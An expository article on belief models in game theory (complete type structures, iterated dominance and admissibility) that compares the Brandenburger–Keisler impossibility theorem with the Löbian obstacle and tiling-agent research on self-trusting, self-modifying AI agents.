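In Abramsky and Zvesper's setting, a result known as Lambek's lemma implies that the types of a terminal model match the permitted beliefs one for one, so every terminal model is complete. If the permitted beliefs included a different one for every set of states, the types would have to match all of these sets, which Cantor's theorem rules out. Brandenburger and Keisler wrote that they knew of no general account of how universal, complete and terminal models are related, and Abramsky and Zvesper offer their methods as a way to develop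 one.

A complete type structure still has a hole at D if we ask what its types assume. In Brandenburger and Dekel's model, each type has a *support*, the smallest closed set to which it gives probability 1. If we let a type consider possible exactly the states in its support, we get a belief model, and the impossibility theorem applies. For each state, some type is certain of it, and some type has the whole set of states as its support, so the test the model fails must be test 5. No type's support is exactly the set of states where D is true, even though every permitted probability distribution belongs to some type.

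## Checking which theorems about rational play survive

Game theorists use complete type structures to justify predictions about how rational players will act. The impossibility theorem shows that even these structures lack some beliefs, but the predictions do not depend on the missing ones. To derive them, we need players who believe that the other player is rational, players who believe that the other believes this, and so on. We never need a player who assumes "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Some of the theorems fail anyway, because some complete type structures contain no state in which the players have all the required beliefs about rationality.

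### How missing beliefs change a prediction

A theorem in this field starts from the players' rationality and their beliefs in each other's rationality, and derives the strategies they can choose. The best-known one uses the following conditions on Ann, and the same conditions on Bob:

1. Ann is rational.
2. She also believes, with probability 1, that Bob satisfies condition 1.
3. She also believes, with probability 1, that Bob satisfies condition 2.

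The list continues in the same way without end. If both players satisfy every condition, there is *rationality and common belief in rationality*.

We find the expected prediction by deleting strategies. One strategy *strongly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. We delete every strongly dominated strategy, then every strategy that is strongly dominated in the smaller game, and so on until none remain. The strategies left are *iteratively undominated*.

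Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, illustrate this with a small game. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Center | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Up** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Middle** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

Right always gives Bob 0, and Left always gives him at least 1, so we delete Right. Down then gives Ann 0, so we delete it too. Up, Middle, Left and Center remain.

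Now suppose that each player has only one type. Ann's type is certain that Bob plays Left, and Bob's type is certain that Ann plays Up. Up is Ann's only rational choice and Left is Bob's, and both players satisfy all the conditions. The model therefore predicts Up and Left, which give each player a payoff of 4. It excludes Middle and Center, which would give each player 5, because no type of Ann expects Center and no type of Bob expects Middle.

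Adding one type for each player changes this. Ann's new type is certain that Bob has his new type and plays Center, and Bob's new type is certain that Ann has hers and plays Middle. All four remaining strategies are now consistent with common belief in rationality. A third type of Ann, certain that Bob plays Right, would add nothing to the prediction because, although Down is rational for her, she believes that Bob is irrational.

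Brandenburger and Dekel proved in 1987 that in any type structure, rationality and common belief in rationality lead only to iteratively undominated strategies, and that for each game some type structure allows all of them. Friedenberg and Keisler point out that this structure is built from the iteratively undominated strategies themselves, so using it to justify the prediction that players may choose any of those strategies would be circular. We need a general requirement that the players consider enough beliefs possible, and theorists have usually used completeness.

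### Completeness does not guarantee every hierarchy of beliefs

Friedenberg and Keisler prove that some complete type structures have no state that satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality. Such a structure exists for every finite two-player game in which neither player has a strategy that is optimal whatever the other does. This contradicts the claim, which theorists often made, that in a complete type structure the strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality are exactly the iteratively undominated ones.

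In their example, a type is an infinite sequence of natural numbers. The first number determines which strategies are optimal for the type, and the second limits how many of the conditions it can satisfy. A type whose second number is 5 can satisfy the first five conditions but not the sixth. Every natural number occurs as a second number, so for any n, some types satisfy the first n conditions. No type satisfies all of the conditions, because every type's second number is finite.

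Completeness only requires a type for every belief about the types already in the structure, so it does not supply the missing type. To believe that Bob satisfies every condition, Ann would have to give probability 1 to the set of Bob's types that do, and this set is empty.

The structure contains every possible beginning of a hierarchy of beliefs, up to any finite level, but it lacks some infinite hierarchies.

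The classic theorem holds if the type sets are also compact and the belief maps are continuous, meaning that nearby types have nearby beliefs. For a given strategy, the types that make it optimal and satisfy the first condition then form a closed set. Those that also satisfy the second condition form a closed subset of that set, and so on. Nested non-empty closed sets in a compact space always have a common member, so some type satisfies all the conditions.

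Compact type sets alone do not guarantee a state of common belief in rationality. Friedenberg and Keisler relabel the types in their first example to get a second one with compact type sets but discontinuous belief maps. The relabeling changes which types are close to each other but does not change anyone's beliefs, so there is still no such state.

Their positive theorem does not need these topological conditions. If a type structure contains every hierarchy that occurs in some structure with finitely many types, the prediction is exactly the iteratively undominated strategies. The universal models from the literature meet this requirement.

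All of these are ordinary theorems. Set theory matters only when asking whether every complete type structure contains all second-order beliefs, such as what Ann believes about the probability Bob gives to Up. A complete type structure does contain them if its type sets are Polish spaces, a broad class that covers the ones theorists normally use. For more general type sets, Friedenberg and Keisler prove that if ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, is consistent, then it cannot be used to prove that every complete type structure contains these beliefs, even when the belief maps are continuous.

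Friedenberg and Keisler's proof uses structures in which players' beliefs at each finite level concentrate on isolated possibilities. In such a structure, Ann can't treat all the probabilities between 0 and 1 that Bob might give to Up as equally likely. A complete structure of this kind exists unless we can extend the usual measure of length to every subset of the interval from 0 to 1, and ZFC does not prove that we can. They leave open whether ZFC can prove that there is a complete, continuous structure that lacks some finite-level beliefs. Predictions from finitely many of the conditions survive either way, because every complete structure contains the finite-level beliefs they require.

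### Weak dominance needs a different kind of belief

One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it never pays less and sometimes pays more. A strategy is *admissible* if no strategy, including a random mixture of strategies, weakly dominates it. *Iterated admissibility* means deleting all of both players' weakly dominated strategies in each round. (Unlike with strong dominance, the order of deletion can change the result.)

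Lee (2009), in *Epistemic Foundations of Iterated Admissibility*, gives majority voting as an application. If everyone expects the others to vote truthfully, a voter with a minority opinion may see no reason to vote truthfully too, since their vote will not change the result. But their vote would change the result in at least one case, so a voter who rules nothing out votes truthfully.

It is harder to justify iterated admissibility than iterated strong dominance. Lee uses a game from a 1992 paper by Larry Samuelson to show why:

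| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Up** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Up weakly dominates Down, and if we delete Down, Left is better for Bob. Iterated admissibility therefore predicts Up and Left. But if Ann follows this reasoning and becomes certain of Left, Up and Down both give her a payoff of 1, so she has no reason to avoid Down. She has a reason only if she gives Right some probability, which seems to conflict with being certain that Bob will reason as predicted and choose Left.

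*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) resolves this with *lexicographic beliefs*, which are finite lists of probability distributions, or hypotheses, in order of priority. A player chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the first hypothesis and uses the later ones only to break ties. If Ann's first hypothesis is that Bob plays Left and her second is that he plays Right, then Up and Down tie under the first, and she chooses Up because it has the higher payoff under the second. She has not ruled out Right, but she considers it infinitely less likely than Left.

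Brandenburger and colleagues call a player rational if the player's strategy is optimal in this sense and the player's belief rules nothing out. They also use the word "assumes", but with a different meaning from the one in the 2006 theorem. Here, Ann *assumes* a statement about Bob if she considers it infinitely more likely than its negation:

- Her hypotheses up to some point in the list give the statement probability 1.
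- All her later hypotheses give it probability 0.
- If an open set of Bob's states contains some states where the statement is true, at least one hypothesis gives those states positive probability.

The last requirement keeps Ann from neglecting part of what she assumes. For example, if Ann assumes that Bob is rational, and either of two strategies would be rational for him, she must take both seriously before she considers the possibility that he is irrational.

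When Bob has finitely many states, Ann assumes one set for each hypothesis in her list. The first set contains the states possible under her first hypothesis, the second contains the states possible under either of her first two, and so on. In a belief model, she assumes only one set in each state.

### Finitely many rounds

*Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) discusses a game that we can describe as a choice of how to spend an evening. Ann can stay home, which pays both players 2, or go to a concert or a film. Bob chooses between the concert and the film.

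| | Bob: concert | Bob: film |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: home** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: film** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Staying home always gives Ann a higher payoff than the film, so we delete her film option. The film is then weakly dominated for Bob, because both of his choices give him 2 if Ann stays home, but the concert gives him 1 instead of 0 if she goes to the concert. We delete his film option too. Ann now prefers the concert to staying home, so after a third round of deletion only the concert remains for each player.

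Brandenburger and colleagues give a small type structure for a game of this form that leads to a different prediction. Each player has one type. Ann's first hypothesis is that Bob will go to the film and her second is that he will go to the concert, so she stays home. Bob's first hypothesis is that Ann will stay home, his second is that she will go to the film, and his third is that she will go to the concert, so he goes to the film. Both are rational and assume that the other is, at every level. As in the coordination game, Bob may rank Ann's irrational options in any order because she has only one type.

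Adding a type of Ann that expects Bob to go to the concert changes the prediction here too. Going to the concert is rational for this type, while choosing the film would not be rational for any possible type of Ann. So if Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he goes to the concert, and if Ann foresees this, she joins him.

With strong dominance, a small type structure can leave out some of the iteratively undominated strategies but can't add others. Here, however, the small structure predicts that Ann stays home, a strategy that iterated admissibility deletes. In general, the predictions form what Brandenburger and colleagues call a *self-admissible set*. Each strategy in the set is admissible, both in the whole game and against the other player's strategies in the set. If a mixture of strategies always gives a player the same payoffs as a strategy in the set, the strategies in the mixture must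 also be in the set. Every self-admissible set of a game is the prediction of some type structure. The evening game has three non-empty self-admissible sets.

Brandenburger and colleagues require completeness to single out iterated admissibility. A type structure is complete in their sense if it has a type for every lexicographic belief that rules nothing out, and at least one type whose belief rules something out. They include the second condition because if Ann considers everything possible, she should also consider it possible that Bob rules something out.

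We can reuse the earlier list of conditions, with "assumes" in place of "believes, with probability 1". Theorem 9.1 of *Admissibility in Games* then states that, in a complete type structure, the strategies of players who satisfy the first m conditions are exactly those that survive m rounds of deletion.

In the evening game, we need three conditions to predict that Ann goes to the concert. Completeness provides a type of Ann with these hypotheses:

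1. Bob is rational and assumes that Ann is rational, so he goes to the concert.
2. Bob is rational but does not assume that she is. He probably goes to the concert but might go to the film.
3. Bob is irrational. Again, he probably goes to the concert.

If "probably" means a probability of more than two thirds, the concert is Ann's best choice under each hypothesis. The general proof builds a belief in the same way, starting with the most sophisticated versions of Bob.

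### Why the players cannot go all the way

In every finite game, the deletion of strategies stops after some number of rounds, so Theorem 9.1 covers each game separately. But the number of conditions required depends on the game. Brandenburger and colleagues wanted a single condition that would work for all games. The natural candidate was *rationality and common assumption of rationality*, which requires both players to satisfy every condition on the list.

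Their Theorem 10.1 shows that if a type structure is complete and continuous, and at least one player is not indifferent, then no state satisfies rationality and common assumption of rationality. A player is indifferent if their own choice of strategy never changes their payoff, whatever the other player does.

The strategies in the evening game stop changing after three rounds, but the sets of Bobs who satisfy the conditions keep shrinking, because for every m some Bobs satisfy the first m conditions but not the next. Ann has to consider the Bobs who satisfy condition 1 infinitely more likely than the rest, those who also satisfy condition 2 infinitely more likely than those who satisfy only condition 1, and so on. Each condition requires another level of likelihood, but her list of hypotheses is finite.

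The same hypothesis can serve for two conditions only if the sets of Bobs who satisfy them have the same *closure*, which means that every Bob who satisfies the weaker condition also satisfies the stronger one or has others arbitrarily close to him who do. In a complete and continuous structure, this requirement fails infinitely often. Brandenburger and colleagues do not know whether infinite lists of hypotheses would help, but they suspect the problem is that the list has a first hypothesis.

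This theorem is easy to confuse with the 2006 impossibility theorem, which has two of the same authors and uses the words "complete" and "assumes":

| | The 2006 theorem | Theorem 10.1 (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| What is impossible | a belief model that is complete for its first-order language | common assumption of rationality in a complete, continuous type structure |
| Do complete models exist, as defined there? | no | yes |
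| Meaning of "Ann assumes X" | she considers exactly the states in X possible | she considers X infinitely more likely than its negation |
| Do payoffs matter? | no | yes, at least one player must not be indifferent |
| Source of the problem | the diagonal formula | a finite list of hypotheses |

We can't infer either theorem from the other just because they use the same words. Limiting the players' language to avoid the diagonal formula doesn't by itself make common assumption of rationality possible.

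### Why the same problem does not arise in game trees

In 2002 Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi used complete type structures to justify *extensive-form rationalizability*, a way of solving games in which players observe earlier moves. Suppose Ann first decides whether to stay home, and Bob learns of her decision before he chooses between the concert and the film. If he sees that she has gone out, he can believe she is rational only if he thinks she is going to the concert. He therefore goes there too, and Ann goes out because she foresees this.

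Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe such players with beliefs for each situation they may face, including surprising ones. A player *strongly believes* a statement if they give it probability 1 in every situation consistent with it. As Brandenburger and colleagues report, Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that in a complete type structure, rationality and m levels of strong belief in rationality lead to exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of extensive-form rationalizability.

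This result resembles Theorem 9.1, but there is no counterpart here to Theorem 10.1. The *Supplement to "Admissibility in Games"* (2008) explains the difference. We want Bob to give Ann credit for as much sophistication as the evidence allows. He can do this if any evidence he might receive is consistent either with her satisfying all the conditions or with her satisfying only finitely many of them, so that there is a last one for him to believe.

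In a game tree, Bob's evidence consists of Ann's moves. In Battigalli and Siniscalchi's compact and continuous structures, if her moves are consistent with every finite number of conditions, they are also consistent with all the conditions together. Common strong belief in rationality is therefore possible.

Admissibility requires Bob to be prepared for any open set of Ann's states, as if he might learn that her state lies in it. In a complete and continuous structure, some open set contains states that satisfy any given finite number of the conditions, but no state that satisfies them all. If Bob learned that Ann's state was in this set, there would be no highest level of sophistication he could credit her with.

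### Ways to recover iterated admissibility

Brandenburger and colleagues asked whether common assumption of rationality becomes possible if we drop continuity. Keisler and Lee independently proved in 2009 that it does. Their paper *Common Assumption of Rationality* (2023) shows that every finite game has a complete, discontinuous type structure with a state where common assumption of rationality holds. It also shows that whenever common assumption of rationality is possible in a complete type structure, the predicted strategies are exactly the iteratively admissible ones.

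Keisler and Lee choose which types are close to each other so that, from some point on, the sets of players who satisfy the conditions all have the same closure. One hypothesis can then serve for infinitely many conditions. The choice depends on the game, and they leave open whether a single structure could work for all games with the same strategies.

Early commentators attributed Theorem 10.1 to the richness of complete structures. For example, Barelli and Galanis (2010) wrote in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality* that the theorem suggests iterated admissibility requires players to know something about each other beforehand. They proposed to justify iterated admissibility instead with ordinary type structures and a different notion of rationality.

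Keisler and Lee give a good reason to doubt this interpretation. They start with a complete structure in which common assumption of rationality is possible, and add open sets until the structure is continuous. The types and their beliefs stay the same, so both structures contain the same hierarchies, but common assumption of rationality is possible only in the first. Players in the second must be more cautious to count as assuming something, because they have to take more open sets into account.

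The discontinuous solution is somewhat hard to interpret, because whether Ann assumes that Bob is rational can depend on which of his types we call close, even if that choice changes nothing she believes about him.

Another solution is to weaken "assumes". According to Keisler and Lee, Yang proved in 2015 that iterated admissibility follows in a complete and continuous structure if Ann only has to take into account each *strategy* consistent with what she assumes, rather than each open set of strategies and types. This helps because there are finitely many strategies, so the rounds of deletion eventually stop. After that, the strategies Ann has to consider no longer change, even though the sets of types keep shrinking.

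Catonini and De Vito use a still weaker notion, *cautious belief*, and also require players to be cautious only about each other's strategies. They prove that common cautious belief in cautious rationality leads to iterated admissibility in a type structure that contains all hierarchies of lexicographic beliefs. In an arbitrary structure, it leads to a self-admissible set.

Completeness alone is again not enough to give the iterated admissibility prediction. Catonini and De Vito adapt Friedenberg and Keisler's argument to show that every non-degenerate game has some complete structure that does not give it.

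Another advantage of Catonini and De Vito's approach is that it has a version in which everyone is cautious and is certain at every level that everyone else is. Under the earlier justifications, players in some games cannot be certain of each other's caution. Catonini and De Vito's version fits situations in which caution is common and everyone is aware of it.

### Before relying on a theorem about complete type structures

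A modeler who finds a theorem that begins "in a complete type structure" should check the following:

1. **Which beliefs have types?** For Friedenberg and Keisler, these are all probability distributions over the other player's strategies and types. For *Admissibility in Games*, they are the lexicographic beliefs that rule nothing out, plus at least one that does.
2. **How many levels does the theorem use?** A result for every finite m does not imply that some state satisfies all levels at once.
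3. **Does any state satisfy the conditions?** "Players who satisfy them choose only these strategies" is true but useless if there are no such players.
4. **Are there topological conditions?** If the theorem requires compact type sets or continuous belief maps, find out whether they only ensure that all hierarchies are present or also affect what counts as assuming something.
5. **What must players do with a statement?** Believing, strongly believing, assuming and cautiously believing that the other player is rational can lead to different predictions, even in the same game.
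6. **Did the theorist choose the structure for this game?** If so, a change in the payoffs may require a new structure.
7. **Is the game finite?** Brandenburger and colleagues warn that an infinite game might need all the levels, so a theorem for finitely many rounds may not be enough.
8. **Should the structure be complete at all?** If the players share a history that rules out some beliefs, a smaller structure may describe them better, and the appropriate prediction may be a self-admissible set that iterated admissibility would exclude.

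## Comparing the result with the Löbian obstacle

Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem concerns what players can believe about each other, while the *Löbian obstacle* concerns what an agent that reasons by proof can establish about its own reasoning. Unless its system is inconsistent, such an agent cannot prove that everything provable in that system is true, so it cannot use that claim to justify approving a successor. Both results rely on self-reference and seem to limit how well agents can understand agents like themselves. But the proofs work differently, and players in standard belief models have a kind of self-trust that the obstacle rules out.

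### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". If T is *sound*, everything it proves is true, so □P → P holds for every statement P. However, Löb's theorem, which Martin Hugo Löb published in 1955, shows that T can prove □P → P only if it already proves P.

For example, suppose T proves "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that 2 + 2 = 5. Since T can also disprove 2 + 2 = 5, T is inconsistent. This special case is equivalent to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because proving the conditional would amount to proving that T never proves 2 + 2 = 5, and so that T is consistent.

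Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recounts that Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that state their own provability. If H is such a sentence, T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T also proves H.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Arithmetic can express such a sentence because we can give every sentence a code number, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. The proof also needs three facts about T:

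- If T proves X, it also proves □X.
- T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- T proves □X → □□X.

Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. L is equivalent to □L → P, so T proves □L → □(□L → P).
2. By the second fact, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2, this gives □L → □P.
4. We supposed that T proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
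6. By the first fact, T proves □L. Together with step 4, this gives P.

If P is a contradiction, L is equivalent to Gödel's sentence, "T does not prove this sentence". The belief version of the Knower paradox uses the same sentence with "Ann believes" in place of "T proves".

### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky credits Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano with substantial refinements at a 2012 workshop. An agent *tiles* if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

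Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't predict what the successor will do, since otherwise it could do those things itself. But it knows the rule, so for any action b it can prove "if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe".

To approve the successor, the agent has to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only for actions it can already prove safe. So the agent would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building it.

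The problem is worst for an action b that is obviously unsafe. The agent can prove that b is unsafe, but it also has to prove that the successor will never do b. To do that, it has to prove that T does not prove "b is safe". This would imply that T is consistent, which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be arithmetic together with the agent's knowledge of its surroundings. T₁ adds the assumption that T₀ is sound, in the form "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ is five soundness assumptions above T₀:

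| Agent | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₅ | T₄ |
| 1st successor | T₄ | T₃ |
| 2nd successor | T₃ | T₂ |
| 3rd successor | T₂ | T₁ |
| 4th successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| 5th successor | T₀ | none of these |

Each successor can prove less than the agent that built it. The original can prove that T₄ is consistent, for example, but the first successor cannot. If we start with a hundred soundness assumptions, the same problem returns after a hundred generations.

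A successor that reasons in a stronger system is no easier to approve. T₁ proves everything that T₀ does, so if T₀ could prove T₁ sound, it could also prove itself sound. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe this form of the obstacle, which prevents an agent from consistently trusting reasoners more powerful than itself.

### Where the two results differ

Abramsky and Zvesper trace both Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the Brandenburger–Keisler argument to Lawvere's lemma, so the impossibility result and the Löbian obstacle are distantly related. The more detailed comparison below follows from the two proofs and does not come from the literature.

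| | Löbian obstacle | Brandenburger–Keisler theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What is self-referential? | the sentence L, which mentions its own provability | the formula D, which checks whether Bob rules out the same state of Ann that D is about |
| What supplies the self-reference? | code numbers for sentences | the possibility relations, which lead from Ann to Bob and back to Ann |
| What is impossible? | a consistent system of this kind that proves its own soundness | a belief model without holes for its first-order language |
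| What do we have to give up? | approving successors by proving our own system sound | completeness, or part of the players' language |

Brandenburger and Keisler's proof does not use a proof system for the players. The definition of "believes" implies that Ann believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, so giving her more axioms or more time to search for proofs would not fill the hole. Pacuit derives the paradox in a proof system, but the analyst uses that system to reason about the players.

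The two proofs also rely on different properties of belief and provability. Löb's proof uses □X → □□X, which for beliefs would mean that if Ann believes X, she believes that she believes X. Brandenburger and Keisler's proof does not need this property, but it needs the notion of assuming. Löb's proof has no counterpart to assuming, because "T proves" behaves like "believes".

The two results are most alike in how repairs fail. We can add the soundness of T₀ as an axiom, but this gives us a new theory T₁, whose own soundness is a different statement. Similarly, we can add a state of Ann in which she is certain that Bob is in the state where he assumes D, but adding it changes where D is true. In both cases, the repair addresses the old system or model but creates a new one with the same problem.

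### Players can trust their own beliefs

To compare self-trust directly, we need a model where Ann also has beliefs about herself. The standard logic for such beliefs is KD45, which has the following principles, with □ now standing for "Ann believes":

- **K:** if she believes X → Y and believes X, she believes Y.
- **D:** she never believes a contradiction.
- **4:** if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
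- **5:** if she does not believe something, she believes that she does not.

In KD45, Ann believes at every state that whatever she believes is true. In symbols, □(□P → P) holds for every P. This is because, by principles 4 and 5, she has the same beliefs at every state she considers possible as in her actual state, which Yamada proves as a lemma. If she believes P at one of those states, she also believes it in her actual state, so P is true at every state she considers possible, including that one.

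In the original model of Matching Pennies, Ann can have a false belief that she believes is true, if we let her be certain of her own type and strategy. When Ann plays U with type vᵃ and Bob plays R with type wᵇ, she is certain that he plays L. In the only state she considers possible, she has this same belief and Bob plays L, so she believes that her belief is true.

Löb's theorem has a counterpart in logic, the principle □(□P → P) → □P. Ann already trusts her beliefs about every statement, so if this principle held for her, she would believe every statement, including contradictions. Principle D rules out believing contradictions, so Löb's principle fails at every state of every KD45 model.

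Provability logic, which adopts Löb's principle, uses models where every chain of possibilities ends. No state is possible from the last state in a chain, so every statement counts as proved there. These last states reflect the fact that T cannot prove its own consistency. Belief models do not allow them, because a player must consider at least one state possible at every state.

All three facts about T in Löb's proof also hold for Ann's beliefs in KD45, so the model must lack the sentence L. Suppose P is a contradiction, so that L is true exactly where Ann does not believe L. Ann has the same beliefs at all the states that are possible for her. If she believes L, then L is true at all of these states, but she also believes L at all of them, which makes it false there. If she does not believe L, then L is true at all of them, so she does believe it. Therefore no set of states can be L.

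General self-trust therefore fails in provability logic because the sentence L exists there, while KD45 includes self-trust, which rules out L for most statements P.

### Whether belief logic should have the sentence L

Ahrenbach objects that agents with human-like reasoning can understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so a logic for such agents should include them. Adding them makes KD45 inconsistent, because we can derive Löb's principle and use it to derive a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logic of knowledge, S5, has the same problem, and offers two weaker logics that avoid it.

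Ahrenbach responds to the suggestion that we leave out self-referential sentences by pointing out that game theorists already use one, the definition of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. However, common knowledge appears only positively in its own definition, and definitions of this kind always have a solution in a model. L appears in its own definition as the condition of an "if", which works like a negation. We can therefore accept common knowledge without accepting L, just as Brandenburger and Keisler's positive language can include the negation of D without including D.

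Ahrenbach's objection is stronger against KD45 as a complete account of agents who can read sentences. Ann can wonder about L even if no set of states corresponds to it, and a belief model cannot represent this. But dropping principles 4 and 5 would not make complete belief models possible, because Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem does not depend on those principles.

### Separating trust from provability

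One proposed response to the obstacle is that an agent doesn't need to prove its system sound. People rely on their reasoning without such a proof, and any agent that acts on its proofs already treats them as a guide to the world. On this view, soundness is about how a system relates to the world, so the agent should hold it as a belief outside the system. It can then extend the same trust to a successor that uses the same system.

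Critics reply that this only moves the obstacle. If the agent uses T and also believes that T is sound, it effectively reasons in a stronger system, T₁. It can approve successors that use only T, but not ones that also rely on that belief, so it still cannot approve an agent exactly like itself. Critics also object that the proposal does not specify an agent that would make different decisions.

Supporters answer that the successor's other beliefs do not matter if it only has to produce proofs in T. This works if the successor hands over its proofs, because the agent can then check each one and derive its conclusion without assuming that T is sound. Löb's theorem only prevents the agent from promising in advance to accept whatever the successor proves. The obstacle therefore remains if the successor must act on its own, especially if it must decide whether to build another agent.

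### Letting the system refer to an unspecified number

Benja Fallenstein proposed another response, *parametric polymorphism*. The agent's system has an extra symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. For every statement φ(κ), the system includes the axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the system itself proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

The agent's rule is to take an action only if it can prove that nothing unsafe will happen in the next κ steps. Suppose it wants to spend one safe step building a successor with the same system and the same rule:

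1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise, the successor will act only on a proof that the κ steps after it starts are safe.
3. By the axiom, the first κ − 1 of those steps are safe.
4. Together with the step spent on building the successor, this makes κ safe steps.

The agent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve another in the same way, and none of them needs a weaker system.

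This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the system cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. The system is also sound if arithmetic is. When κ is 0, the new axioms require nothing, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. This makes the axioms true for κ = 1, since they then only require that everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. We can repeat the argument for every natural number.

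The discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* includes the objection that the chain of agents is effectively finite, because some agent will eventually discover that κ is smaller than its position in the chain. The reply is that the agents never discover anything about κ, so each one can build another. We can see from outside that a chain of such agents is safe for any number of steps. The weakness is that the agents can't prove that κ is at least 100, so they can't use this reasoning to prove that the next 100 steps are safe.

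A third approach is to limit the agent's environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on an earlier result that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove that their environment has suitable properties. It shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are environments of this kind. The agents depart from a fallback plan only when they can improve on it, rather than looking for the best possible plan.

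### Giving up certainty

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport review another way to avoid the obstacle in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the agent gives a statement a probability strictly between two values, it is certain that the probability lies strictly between them, but it need not know the exact probability.

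For example, let G be the sentence "I give G a probability below ½". If the agent gave G a probability below ½, it would be certain of this and so certain of G. If it gave G more than ½, it would be certain that G is false. So it gives G exactly ½. It knows that this probability is within any given margin of ½ but is unsure whether it is below ½, and this small doubt prevents the contradiction.

Removing an impossibility proof does not by itself give us an agent that trusts itself. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not go on to prove that probabilistic agents tile, and that Christiano and colleagues' framework is not computationally feasible.

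Demski and colleagues prove their own theorems for agents that choose actions by expected utility. In *updateless decision theory*, an agent chooses the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behavior affects how well it does. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in a single calculation, so it has no later decision to trust.

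The other version chooses one action at a time, which can go wrong. Suppose you press a red or a green button, forget doing so, and are told that you are now pressing a second time. You get $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If you assign probability p to your other choice being green, the expected payoff is 10p dollars for green and 5(1 − p) dollars for red. You choose red whenever p is less than one third, although green both times would pay more. An agent that chooses this way would have a reason to modify itself.

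Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination problems do not occur. They also assume that each modification forces just one action in one other situation. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as pretending to do so, given that it will take the forced action anyway.
2. This is worth at most as much as pretending and then taking the best available action in the other situation.
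3. The agent expects its own choice in that situation to be at least as good as the best action.
4. It knows that it will choose by its usual rule, so it can leave the decision to its later self.

The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it does not know what it will choose later. Proof-based agents had trouble with this kind of trust.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is a strong requirement. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations without fully explaining how the agent forms them. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens step 3 by allowing an error ε in how the agent values its future choice. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so self-modification can look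 better by at most ε. This does not guarantee that the agent will tile, because any remaining error could give it a reason to modify itself.

Using probabilities helps with the Löbian obstacle because the agent no longer needs to be certain about itself. It does not solve Brandenburger and Keisler's problem in the same way, since even a complete type structure has a hole at D, and that hole does not come from requiring certainty about oneself.

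### Self-trust in work from 2026

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the Löbian obstacle, which it takes to rule out full certification of a successor. It aims only for approximate trust over a limited period, so the agent never has to verify itself exactly.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a similar limit without Löb's theorem, for agents that must verify a modification before adopting it. It uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets us write programs whose behavior depends on their own code. The self-reference is again in a coded description, but the limit is on which modifications a program can verify rather than which statements a system can prove.

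*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that having each system certified by another leads to an endless regress if every supervisor can run any program and can modify itself in ways that may disrupt its verdicts. No algorithm can determine in every case whether such a supervisor's verdict will survive its next modification. This regress keeps adding supervisors that themselves need certification, whereas the chain from T₅ descends and ends at a system that cannot certify any further system.

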